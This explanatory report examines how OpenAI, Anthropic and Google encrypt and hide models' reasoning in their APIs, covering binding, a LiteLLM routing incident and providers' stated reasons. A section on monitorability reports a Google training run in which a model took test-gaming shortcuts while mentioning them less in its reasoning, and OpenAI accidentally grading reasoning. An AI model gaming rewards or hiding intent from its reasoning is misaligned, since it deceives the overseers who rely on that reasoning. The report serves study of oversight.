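# Encrypted model state in commercial AI APIs: what providers hide, why, and who can inspect it

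## What an AI API hides and how encrypted state travels

Encrypted model state is data that an AI company gives its customer in a form only the company can read. When the customer's software calls a language model over the internet, the model produces working material along with its answer, mainly the step-by-step text it writes before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep that text from their customers, but their services often need it again moments later to continue the same task. So the company encrypts the text, sends it to the customer, and has the customer send it back with the next request.

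Encrypted state mainly carries the model's reasoning, but it also carries other content. *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (Ronacher, 2025) describes search results that come back as an encrypted blob, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex encrypts instructions that one model instance gives another. People outside the company want to read the hidden text because it is the closest thing there is to an account of why a model did what it did.

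### Calls, tokens and reasoning

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another. A customer's program sends the AI company's servers a request that names a model and contains some text, and gets a structured reply. In the simplest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the program sends "Hello, Claude" and receives "Hello!" along with a count of the tokens used, 12 for the input and 6 for the output. Providers bill by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. The customer is usually a developer or a company, and the person using the finished app may never know which model answers.

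Many current models write more text than users see. Before the answer, they produce intermediate text called reasoning or chain of thought. Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* explains that models learn in training to write ordinary text into a scratchpad first, and software on the server separates the scratchpad from the answer. The tokens used for this text, called reasoning tokens, can easily outnumber the visible ones. Anthropic's guide includes a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for ant, where the answer is one letter but the response uses 32 output tokens. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, o4-mini used 148 output tokens to respond to a request for a joke, and 128 of them were reasoning tokens.

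Raw reasoning is the text exactly as the model wrote it. Customers of the three companies can get at most a reasoning summary, a shorter account for human readers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a model other than the one the customer called writes Claude's summaries. This concealment is not inherent to language models, since anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models and read their raw reasoning in full.

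### Stateless and stateful services

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the text it receives must include everything it should take into account. Somebody therefore has to store the conversation. With a stateless API, the customer's software stores it and sends the whole history with every request. With a stateful API, the provider stores it, and the customer sends the new message and an identifier for the old ones.

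Ronacher points out that when every request resends the whole conversation, each request grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the total sent grows with the square of that number. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the tenth request carries 10,000 and the ten requests together carry 55,000.

The companies have chosen different defaults. Anthropic's Messages API is stateless unless the developer opts into a trial feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's Responses API saves each response for 30 days by default, and developers can switch that off. Google's newer Interactions API also keeps the history on Google's servers by default and lets developers opt out. Some customers have to opt out because their contracts include zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts and responses after processing them. Others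 prefer to keep their own records. Ronacher found stored state harder to work with because he has seen the Responses API get stuck in ways he could not recover from, and he could not tell what happens when the developer's records and the provider's diverge.

When a stateless API hides the model's reasoning, the customer cannot send that reasoning back with the next request. This matters little for a plain question and answer, but a good deal when the model uses tools, which are functions that the customer's software runs for the model, such as a database search. The model writes a call with the function's name and inputs, and its response stops there until the software returns a result.

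When a model calls a tool, it is still partway through its task. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have the call and the result but not the plan that led to the call. OpenAI found that sending the reasoning back improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. Older models discarded reasoning once the user sent a new message. More recent ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, can use the reasoning from every earlier turn, so a long conversation now accumulates a lot of ciphertext.

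### A flight, a taxi and three requests

An encrypted reasoning block is raw reasoning that the provider returns as ciphertext. Google calls it a "thought signature", Anthropic a "signature" and OpenAI "encrypted content". Google's *Thought Signatures* shows the whole cycle in an example conversation. A traveller asks an app to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before. The app's developer, who is Google's customer, has given the model descriptions of two functions, one for flight status and one for taxis.

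| Request | The app sends | Readable part of the reply | Encrypted part of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller's message and the two function descriptions | A call to the flight function, for AA100 | Block A |
| 2 | Everything so far, including the flight call and block A, plus the result: delayed, departure 12 PM | A call to the taxi function, for 10 AM | Block B |
| 3 | Everything so far, including the taxi call and block B, plus the result: booking succeeded | The answer for the traveller | Block C, if the model reasoned again |

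The first request contains nothing to decrypt. The model, running on Google's servers, writes its reasoning in ordinary text and then writes the flight call. The server encrypts the reasoning, attaches it to the call as block A and sends both to the app. The app then looks up the flight without Google's involvement.

The second request sends block A back to the provider's server, the only place where anyone can decrypt it. The server decrypts the block and puts the text back in its original place in the conversation, and the model reads on from there to the flight result. Anthropic and OpenAI describe this step more fully than Google does. Anthropic's server decrypts the block to rebuild the prompt, the complete text the model receives. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI says it decrypts the block in memory, never writes it to disk, and discards the text after producing the next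 response.

The flight function returned "delayed" and "12 PM" without specifying whether noon was the old departure time or the new one. If the taxi comes at the wrong hour, the developer can see that the model chose 10 AM, but not whether it noticed the ambiguity or how it decided between the two readings. That information would be in block B, which the developer can't read.

The third request must contain both A and B, or Google's server rejects it with an error. Block C is optional in later requests, though Google recommends returning it. If a developer brings in a function call from another company's model, and so has no block for it, Google lets them bypass the check by filling the field with one of two fixed phrases it publishes. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* tells developers to return the model's message exactly as it came, and warns that rebuilding it triggers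 an error.

### The lock and the key

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which keeps the text secret and detects tampering. The server encrypts the text with a secret key, and without the key the result looks like noise. The server also uses a secret key to compute a short tag from the ciphertext, and sends the two together. When the block comes back, the server computes the tag again. If anyone has altered a single character, the tags don't match and the server rejects the block before any of it reaches the model.

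The evidence for this comes from outside the companies, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering. Green found that the encrypted blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic get longer when the model reasons more, and that altering the ciphertext causes an error. He thinks OpenAI's blocks use a public format called Fernet, though he calls this partly a guess. Several fields in Anthropic's blocks authenticate one another, so a piece of one block will not work in another.

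Signing is a different operation, despite the names that Anthropic and Google use. A digital signature leaves the text readable. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Green tested the 64-byte field in Anthropic's blocks and concluded that there seemed to be no signature of this kind. A true signature over readable text would let a customer prove to a third party that Claude had written it. Only the holder of the secret key can check these blocks, so a customer or auditor who has one on file still has to ask the provider to check it.

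The provider holds that key and does not share it. A block hides the reasoning from the customer and from a thief who copies the customer's files. It does not hide the reasoning from the provider, whose server has the plain text when the model writes it and again each time the block is sent back. The server decrypts the block before the model reads it. Green demonstrated this by having a model reason about a social security number in one session, then replaying the encrypted block in a new session on a different account, where GPT-5.5 produced the number unprompted. He inferred that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. Anthropic's blocks also work across its own service, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with exceptions for some newer models, which also suggests a shared key.

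Both companies have since restricted where a block works, a practice known as binding. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block from its newest models works only with the messages, instructions and tool descriptions that came before it, on certain models, and in the account that produced it or a linked one. If the earlier conversation has changed, the request can fail, unless the developer has allowed the server to drop the block and continue. The server drops a block from the wrong model or account without returning an error, and the model answers without that reasoning. OpenAI removes blocks on similar grounds, and from GPT-6.2 onwards it also checks the preceding history and an identifier for the end user. Binding makes a stolen or borrowed block less useful but does not let the customer read one.

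### Who wants to read it

Four parties have a use for the plain text. One is the customer, who wants to find out why its product went wrong. Google's *Gemini thinking* advises developers to study reasoning summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts. The customer may also want to switch providers. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that a developer who switches can carry over the conclusions and some context, but can only reconstruct the model's reasoning.

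An outside auditor, such as an institute that tests models before release, wants to know whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. Two models can give the same harmless answer even if the reasoning of one includes a remark that this looks like a test. Monitorability is the extent to which a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, and an auditor who sees only answers has little basis for judging it.

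A regulator usually gets involved later, often after something has gone wrong. It needs records that show what a system did and help it decide whether the fault lies with the provider or the deployer (the organisation using the system).

The provider's safety monitors are staff and automated systems, including language models, that look for customers who misuse a model and for models that misbehave. The provider already has the key, but its promises to customers about storing and reading data limit what the monitors can do.

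### Five reasons for hiding it

Providers give five reasons for hiding reasoning. One is customer privacy, which they mention most often in connection with zero data retention, where encryption lets the customer hold the state while OpenAI stores none of it. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help-centre article on binding, also describes the risk of a leaked transcript. Reasoning can repeat private information from the conversation, and the customer can't see that information to delete it. Binding reasoning blocks to an account is meant to stop a stranger who finds the transcript from getting a model to reveal their contents. Anthropic advises customers who need to remove a secret from a conversation to delete every block after the point where the secret first appears.

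The commercial reason for encrypting reasoning is to protect against copying. Anthropic says it does so to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. It says this happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI lists the removal of blocks among its safeguards against distillation.

Anthropic and OpenAI give different safety reasons for hiding reasoning. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's reasoning can pick up Claude's abilities without the protections against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells developers who run its downloadable models not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's own instructions to the model.

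Tamper detection protects the integrity of the conversation more than secrecy does. If customers could rewrite the reasoning between requests, they could insert reasoning the model never produced, and the model would continue from it. Anthropic uses the block to verify that Claude produced the reasoning it is about to read.

The remaining reason for hiding reasoning is that it lets the company monitor the model's unfiltered reasoning. A company that shows reasoning to customers has to make it presentable. Training a model to write presentable reasoning may teach it to leave out the incriminating parts while still acting on them, so the company's monitors would be reading a cleaned-up version. If customers never see the reasoning, the company can leave it unfiltered. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1.

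## OpenAI hides reasoning from o1 onwards

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement post, attributes o1's abilities to reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results, and to the long chain of thought the model writes before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and its scores rose the longer OpenAI let it reason.

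The reasoning text was therefore much of what made o1 worth buying, but OpenAI decided to hide it from customers. The post included o1-preview's chain of thought for a few showcase problems. For their own requests, ChatGPT users saw a model-written summary, and API developers got the answer and a token count.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's main argument for hiding the reasoning starts from monitoring. If the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually leads the model to its answer, and people can follow it, OpenAI can read it for warning signs, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This stops working if training teaches the model to write reasoning that people approve of, so OpenAI concluded that it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Reasoning without that training may break those policies, and OpenAI did not want users to see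 that. OpenAI also listed user experience and competitive advantage as factors, without explaining either.

OpenAI did not say how much each factor mattered, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have hidden the reasoning for monitoring alone. It conceded that the decision had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it tried to teach the model to include any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers.

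Another part of the post seems to conflict with this argument. OpenAI reported that building its policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model its values. On a set of difficult prompts, including jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), o1-preview responded safely 93.4% of the time, against 71.4% for GPT-4o. So OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about policy while declaring that it could not train policy compliance onto the reasoning. Both statements can be true if OpenAI taught the model how to think through the rules but never penalized it for what it wrote in its reasoning, though the company did not explain this. If that is what happened, OpenAI's training still influenced the "unaltered" reasoning.

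### Early objections

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the hidden reasoning on the day of the release in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024). He wrote that transparency meant everything to him when he built on language models, and that running a complex prompt without seeing key details of how the model handled it felt like "a big step backwards". He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning. He also disliked paying for reasoning tokens he could not read. OpenAI billed them as output and advised developers to allow around 25,000 of them for prompts that suited the model.

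OpenAI gave API access to o1-preview only to customers who had already spent at least $1,000 on the API. The model could not call tools, so it finished each task in a single response, and developers did not yet need to carry hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

In February 2025, OpenAI began to show more of the reasoning of a newer model, o3-mini, though still not the raw text. Until then, users had seen only summaries, which were sometimes wrong, TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process* (2025). R1, a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed its full reasoning, which let users notice when it was on the wrong track.

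### Encrypted reasoning items

By May 2025, hiding the reasoning had become a practical problem because OpenAI was selling o3 and o4-mini, which call tools in the middle of their reasoning and need that reasoning back to continue. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API had no field for reasoning, but the newer Responses API could keep it on OpenAI's servers.

In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*, software developer Goedecke argues that the new interface exists mainly to hide reasoning. OpenAI promoted it as faster, more flexible and easier to use, but Goedecke says a stateless service can reuse earlier computation and call several tools at once just as well. He thinks developers needed the new interface because they could not send back reasoning that OpenAI refused to show them. He does not mind the secrecy much, but he calls the marketing "a bit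 underhanded". OpenAI's own demonstration partly supports his argument, since the quality gain OpenAI reports comes from giving the model its reasoning back.

OpenAI added encrypted reasoning items for customers who cannot let it store their conversations. In the request, the developer tells OpenAI not to store the response and asks for the encrypted reasoning. OpenAI turns storage off automatically for customers with zero data retention. The response then includes a reasoning item with an identifier, a long string of ciphertext, and a summary if the developer asked for one.

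OpenAI demonstrates this with a question to o3 about the weather in Paris, which goes through the same cycle as the flight and taxi conversation. The ciphertext for that short question is more than a thousand characters long. In the same guide, OpenAI wrote that it shows only summaries of the reasoning "for safety", and did not repeat the competitive reason it had given in 2024.

OpenAI cites the 3% gain on SWE-bench as evidence that returning the reasoning to the model improves results, but it did not publish the two scores behind that figure. The benefit was limited to tasks with tools, because o3 and o4-mini discarded their reasoning once they had answered the user's message.

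The effect on cost may have mattered more. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation on that text and charge less for it. OpenAI applies this caching to prompts of more than 1,024 tokens. The match has to be exact from the beginning. If the model wrote reasoning before it called a tool, and the next request leaves that reasoning out, the match ends at the gap and the provider has to process everything after it again.

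In OpenAI's tests, moving from the Completions API to the Responses API raised cache use from 40% to 80%. For o4-mini, cached input cost 75% less than uncached input. If the two percentages are shares of input tokens, the average input price falls from 70% of the full rate to 40%, a saving of about 43%. But the tests compared two whole interfaces, so returned reasoning may not account for all of the difference.

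Some developers wanted the encrypted items without moving to the Responses API. In *reasoning.encrypted_content support for Chat Completions API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them pointed out that a request carrying its own encrypted reasoning is stateless, which leaves little reason to adopt the new interface. Another participant replied that the older Chat Completions format had nowhere to put such items, and that adding them would break existing programs. The first developer disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had added new kinds of message to that format before, and that a program that never asked for encrypted reasoning would never receive any.

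### Blocks that failed in a different organisation

Developers also wondered where else a block would work. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, another thread on the forum, someone asked whether a conversation could start on OpenAI's own service, continue through the reseller OpenRouter and then move to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A second developer had published one of his own blocks and invited others to try it, but nobody had done so.

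LiteLLM is software that gives developers one interface to many model providers. It can also spread requests over several accounts with the same provider, called deployments, so that a busy product does not hit the usage limit of any one of them. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes what happened to LiteLLM users in February 2026 when those accounts belonged to different organisations.

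In their example, a user calls the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex. LiteLLM sends the first request to a deployment in Azure's eastern US region, and the response includes an encrypted reasoning item. The user's next request includes that item but goes to a deployment in western Europe under a different API key. The server there rejects the request with the error that the encrypted content's organisation identifier does not match the target organisation.

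First requests always worked, so the failures looked intermittent. They became more common as users added deployments. If the software picks a deployment evenly at random, half of follow-up requests go to the wrong deployment when there are two, and four fifths when there are five. LiteLLM had treated its users' deployments as interchangeable, which is reasonable when a conversation consists of readable text that any copy of the model can continue, but not when it includes encrypted reasoning.

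LiteLLM's existing remedies were poor. It could tie each user to one deployment, but the user would lose the spare capacity of the others. It could use the previous response's identifier to choose the deployment, but some programs, including OpenAI's own Codex, do not send one. So Kankute and colleagues had LiteLLM attach a label to the outside of the ciphertext, naming the deployment that produced it. When the block comes back, LiteLLM reads the label, removes it and sends the request to that deployment. It does this even if the deployment is over the limit that would normally divert traffic, because the request would fail anywhere else.

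Errors continued after the first repair because Codex receives responses in pieces as the model writes them, and LiteLLM had labelled only the complete version. A second repair on 3 March fixed this. The rest of the conversation still depends on a single deployment, and if that deployment goes down, the conversation cannot continue elsewhere with its reasoning intact.

The refusals are hard to reconcile with the May 2026 finding that OpenAI's servers accepted blocks made on other accounts, as in Green's test with the social security number. Kankute and colleagues assumed that OpenAI encrypts blocks with a separate key for each organisation, but Green's test suggests a single shared key.

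The error that LiteLLM's users saw is compatible with a shared key. A server without the right key could normally detect only that the block had failed its integrity check, not why. To report an organisation mismatch, the server needed to read an organisation identifier. If the blocks use the Fernet format, as Green suspects, that identifier was probably inside the ciphertext, since Fernet leaves only a few technical fields unencrypted. The server would then have decrypted the other organisation's block, compared the identifiers and rejected the block. On this reading, the servers in both cases had the key, but only those in LiteLLM's case checked which organisation the block belonged to.

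It is unclear why only some servers checked. The difference could come from the model, since LiteLLM's example uses an older one than Green did, or from the host, since the example runs on Azure, which Microsoft operates. OpenAI could also have changed the rule between February and May, or applied it to organisations but not to individual accounts. The check hindered paying customers who were moving their own conversations, but it did not stop a stranger's account from using someone else's block.

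### Testing the monitoring argument

In 2024 OpenAI said it might want to monitor its models' chains of thought in future. It now lists this monitoring as one of its layers of protection, alongside safety training and tests of behaviour, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave when developers do not supervise it directly, but they call this opportunity "fragile".

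Google has since accidentally produced some of the best evidence of that fragility. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that involved reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The run included a penalty for such shortcuts, which Google had mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning.

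Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that did not lead to a production model. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

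The model left about one in nine of its shortcuts out of its reasoning at the start and more than one in three at the end, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed them. Such a monitor would also have suggested that hacking was declining, because the model mentioned it much less even as the signs of hacking in its work increased. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, but the change is large and in the direction OpenAI predicted in 2024.

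OpenAI has had a similar accident. In May 2026 it reported that it had inadvertently graded the reasoning of several released models during training, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Together, the two accidents suggest that the damage depends on how much pressure training puts on the reasoning, and that light pressure may do little harm.

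OpenAI's premise also assumes that untouched reasoning is faithful. This is only partly true, so leaving the reasoning alone preserves useful but incomplete evidence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests in which models' reasoning omitted things that had influenced their answers. In Google's run, the model's reasoning already omitted 11.2% of its shortcuts when training began.

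All of this is a good reason for a company not to train on the reasoning, but a much weaker reason to keep customers from reading it. The model in Google's run changed because training penalised what it wrote, whereas a customer who reads a finished model's reasoning does not change the model.

A model might still write differently if it knew that outsiders were reading its reasoning, but the evidence so far suggests that the effect is small. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities. The study tested whether more than 13 leading models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models complied less than 10% of the time, and telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the figure by at most four percentage points.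 However, the study measured obedience to an instruction, and a model with its own motive to hide something might do better. Cheng also notes that Google's Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do.

OpenAI's case for secrecy therefore depends on how the company would behave. If customers complained about offensive or alarming reasoning, OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to write something nicer. This is plausible, since screenshots of a model considering whether to deceive its user would be bad for business, and customers might prefer a rival whose reasoning looked cleaner. But a company could also publish the reasoning and refuse to train on it. Google already has a similar rule. It says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Such a rule would work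 just as well if customers could read the reasoning.

OpenAI lets developers read the raw reasoning of its gpt-oss models and asks only that they not show it to end users. The same policy on the paid API, whose customers are mostly developers, would address much of the worry about alarming reasoning. It would not stop competitors from copying the reasoning, which may be why OpenAI has not adopted it there.

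Google and OpenAI both trained on raw reasoning by mistake, even though they hid it from customers. Outsiders know about the two cases because the companies looked for the problem and published what they found. Auditors with access to raw reasoning from successive models could have looked for a drop in mentions of shortcuts as large as the one in Google's run, without waiting for an announcement.

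Hiding the reasoning probably does weaken the temptation to polish it, though we can't tell from Google's run by how much. But that temptation comes from the public and paying customers. An auditor who reads raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement won't publish it and isn't a customer, so the monitoring argument gives OpenAI little reason to refuse auditors access.

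## Anthropic and Google offer readable reasoning and then withdraw it

In February 2025, about five months after OpenAI began hiding o1's reasoning, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let customers read the model's reasoning. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains the decision. The text was unpolished. Anthropic normally trains Claude towards a particular character, but it left the reasoning out of that training so that the model could think whatever it needed to reach an answer.

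OpenAI had argued that a company that showed such text would be tempted to tidy it up. Anthropic's release tested that worry only briefly, because its next models, which came out three months later, showed summaries instead.

### Anthropic's arguments in February 2025

Anthropic expected visible reasoning to help people understand and check Claude's answers, and perhaps to get better ones. Its alignment researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to spot possible deception. The company also found the text interesting, and some of its researchers with backgrounds in maths and physics thought Claude worked through hard problems much as they did, trying many angles and checking its results two or three times.

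Anthropic also acknowledged drawbacks to showing the reasoning. Readers might find it cold, and some of it would be wrong or half-baked. Anthropic's own research suggested that models very often act on factors they never mention in their reasoning, so the company warned that reading it could not support strong claims about safety. Attackers might study the text to build better jailbreaks. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that its reasoning would be displayed might start to hide some of it.

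Only some of these objections support hiding the text. A warning would address a cold tone or incomplete reasoning about as well as hiding the text would. The jailbreak worry is a better reason, since an attacker who can read how Claude weighed a request can adjust the next attempt. Anthropic did not list copying by competitors among the drawbacks. It called the feature a research preview and promised to reconsider it for later models.

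Even in this period, Anthropic hid some passages. If its safety systems flagged part of the reasoning, for reasons such as child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, Anthropic encrypted that part. The model could still use it, which mattered because a harmless answer may depend on reasoning about harmful things. Claude app users saw a notice that the rest of the thought process was not available.

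Developers received a separate redacted thinking block, which contained only ciphertext, and had to return it unchanged in conversations that used tools. Anthropic published a test phrase that triggered redaction so that developers could check whether their software handled redacted blocks correctly. Software that returns only the ordinary reasoning blocks drops the redacted ones without warning, which breaks the conversation.

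With redaction, customers could at least tell that Anthropic had removed something and roughly where, and they could read everything around it.

### Summaries from Claude 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. In its launch post, it said a smaller model would condense long reasoning, which would be necessary only about 5% of the time because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. Willison, who had objected to o1's secrecy, was frustrated by the news but thought the summaries sounded quite rare.

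Anthropic gave the press a different explanation. It told Axios that summaries would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new frontier models* (2025) reports that the security concern was adversarial attacks. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* reports that a draft of the launch post, which TechCrunch saw, also gave protecting Anthropic's "competitive advantages" as a reason, but the published post left that out.

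Customers have seen less of the reasoning with each generation since. By April 2026, two of Anthropic's newest models returned a summary only if the developer asked for one, according to the company's *Building with extended thinking*. Anthropic has since made this the default for every model from Claude 5 onwards.

| Models | What the customer can read | What Anthropic encrypts | What the customer pays for |
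|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Raw reasoning, except flagged passages | Flagged passages, plus a signature for verifying each block | All reasoning tokens, including flagged passages |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | A summary, with a more detailed opening; at launch, short reasoning in full | All the raw reasoning | All reasoning tokens; the summary is free |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Nothing by default; a summary on request | All the raw reasoning | All reasoning tokens |
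| Claude 5 and later | Nothing by default; a summary on request, and on some models short progress updates | All the raw reasoning | All reasoning tokens |

Anthropic writes in its documentation that summaries keep the full benefit of the reasoning "while preventing misuse". Misuse could include building a jailbreak or training a competing model on Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic does not specify which it means. It has since said explicitly elsewhere that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, so the competitive reason missing from the 2025 post probably mattered then too.

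Leaving out the summary lets the answer start to appear sooner, because the server does not have to send the reasoning text first. Many products never show reasoning to their users, so they lose nothing. But a developer who accepts the default and later needs to investigate a bad answer will have only the answer and a block of ciphertext. The customer pays the same either way, which causes problems for anyone checking a bill.

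Several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, also reject requests to turn reasoning off, so anyone who uses them has to accept some hidden text whenever the model reasons.

Some recent models also write short progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what they have just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, Claude reports that it has confirmed why a login fails after an hour and is about to edit a file to fix it. Anthropic also summarizes these updates, normally in a sentence or two, and withholds the original wording even though the updates are meant for the user. The model receives the full update when the customer's software sends the block back.

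On six recent Claude models, a request that tries to draw the model's internal reasoning into its answer may be refused, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". In a footnote to its February 2025 post, Anthropic had described a possible compromise in which it would train the model not to reveal its reasoning by default, but to answer truthfully about it when asked, and perhaps to refuse some requests. Anthropic has adopted the concealment and the refusals. The truthful answers would have given customers something in return, but Anthropic's current guide directs developers to the summaries instead.

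### Full reasoning by arrangement

When Anthropic introduced summaries, it offered an exception called Developer Mode. Customers who needed raw reasoning for advanced prompt engineering could contact its sales team to keep full access. In its documentation from October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic no longer used that name but still told customers to contact sales in the "rare cases" where they needed the full output of a Claude 4 model.

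Neither the launch post nor those guides specified who qualified, what access cost or what a customer had to promise. Customers had to negotiate access with a sales team, which suits a large customer tuning a product much better than an auditor or academic, who may want the text to criticise the company.

By November 2026 Anthropic had removed the note about its sales team from its main guide to reasoning. The guide now states that no display setting returns the raw text. Anthropic may still make private exceptions, but a new customer would not learn about them from the guide.

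The exception shows that a provider can hide reasoning from the public and still give it to customers it trusts. Contracts can forbid those customers from training models on the text or publishing it, and Anthropic would know whom to hold responsible. Selective access addresses most of the worry about attackers and copying, though a trusted customer could still break the agreement or suffer a leak.

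### Google replaces raw thoughts in AI Studio

In the same week of May 2025, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google introduced summaries of Gemini's reasoning in the API and in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models and prompts. These were the two main ways customers could use Gemini models. Google had stopped returning raw reasoning through the API some months earlier, but had kept it visible in AI Studio.

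API customers had been getting no reasoning at all, so they gained something, but AI Studio users lost the full text. Their complaints filled a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Massive Regression: Detailed Gemini Thinking Process vanished from AI Studio*. Its opening post drew 107 likes.

Several participants described how they had used the text. One edited long conversations by hand and read the reasoning to decide which parts still helped the model and which were failed attempts, thousands of tokens long, that he could delete. Another cancelled his subscription because he needed to see that Gemini was following his custom instructions. Others had read the reasoning as it appeared so they could catch a misunderstanding in the first paragraph and correct the prompt.

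One participant valued the reasoning because it was blunter than the answer. In it, the model would write that the user was clearly wrong but that the answer should stay polite. Readers who saw that remark knew to reconsider, which they might not have done after reading only the polite answer.

The participants also criticised the summaries. One thought they amounted to little more than "I am thinking…". Another reported that they were "often just plain wrong", and blamed a smaller model for misreading what Gemini had written. A third found that the thinking often disappeared altogether in Chinese conversations. These were annoyed customers who chose to post, so we can't tell from the thread how common the problems were. But their accounts are specific enough to show that some developers relied on the raw text for everyday work.

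Google first asked participants to explain their use cases for raw thoughts. One of them objected to Google taking the feature away and then soliciting "pleading and groveling". Google later conceded that the summaries lacked the "depth and nuance" developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions.

Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identified as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, gave the fullest answer. He agreed that the value of raw thoughts "is clear" and that it seemed reasonable to want them in the API. He called the summaries "purely cosmetic", because Google produces them afterward and the model still reasons in full. He wrote that very few users of the consumer Gemini app read the thoughts, so summaries made a better product there. Bringing raw thoughts back to AI Studio, he said, was "something we can explore".

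Several people feared that Gemini had become worse at reasoning, and the "cosmetic" point addresses that fear. It does not help developers who can no longer see where the reasoning went wrong. Kilpatrick acknowledged that his point about the app was not relevant to AI Studio. Another participant suspected that the real aim was to stop competitors from distilling Gemini, and Kilpatrick's reply did not address this.

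He also predicted that raw thoughts could become a "critical requirement" for all AI systems as models did more of their work inside the reasoning. Models have since moved in that direction and make many tool calls before they answer, but Google still gives its customers at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Thought signatures and the requests Gemini 3 rejects

In the same reply, Kilpatrick pointed developers to thought signatures, which Google had just added. Google describes these as "encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process". This is less specific than Anthropic's statement that its signature contains the full reasoning. A representation might be the exact text or some other form of it, and customers can't find out which.

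In its cloud documentation, Google compares the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume after a function call. Google checks for signatures more strictly with Gemini 3 than with earlier models. The server checks each step the model has taken since the user's last ordinary message, and if the first function call in any of those steps lacks its signature, the server rejects the whole request with an error. This rule applies even at the lowest thinking setting.

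When Gemini makes several calls at once, it attaches a signature only to the first. For example, if a user asks about the weather in Paris and London, it attaches one to the Paris call but not to the London call. The app must return both calls before it lists the results, because a request that alternates calls and results also fails.

Google does not check for signatures on steps from before the user's last message, and Gemini 3 Pro Image accepts requests without signatures. Many developers never notice the rule, because Google's software libraries return the signatures for them.

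Google says it is strict about signatures because they improve the model's use of functions, and OpenAI's tests on returned reasoning support the general point. But a developer might accept slightly worse results to keep a conversation record that contains only readable text, and Gemini 3 does not offer that choice for ordinary function calls. A fixed phrase switches off the signature check, but Google describes it as a last resort that harms performance.

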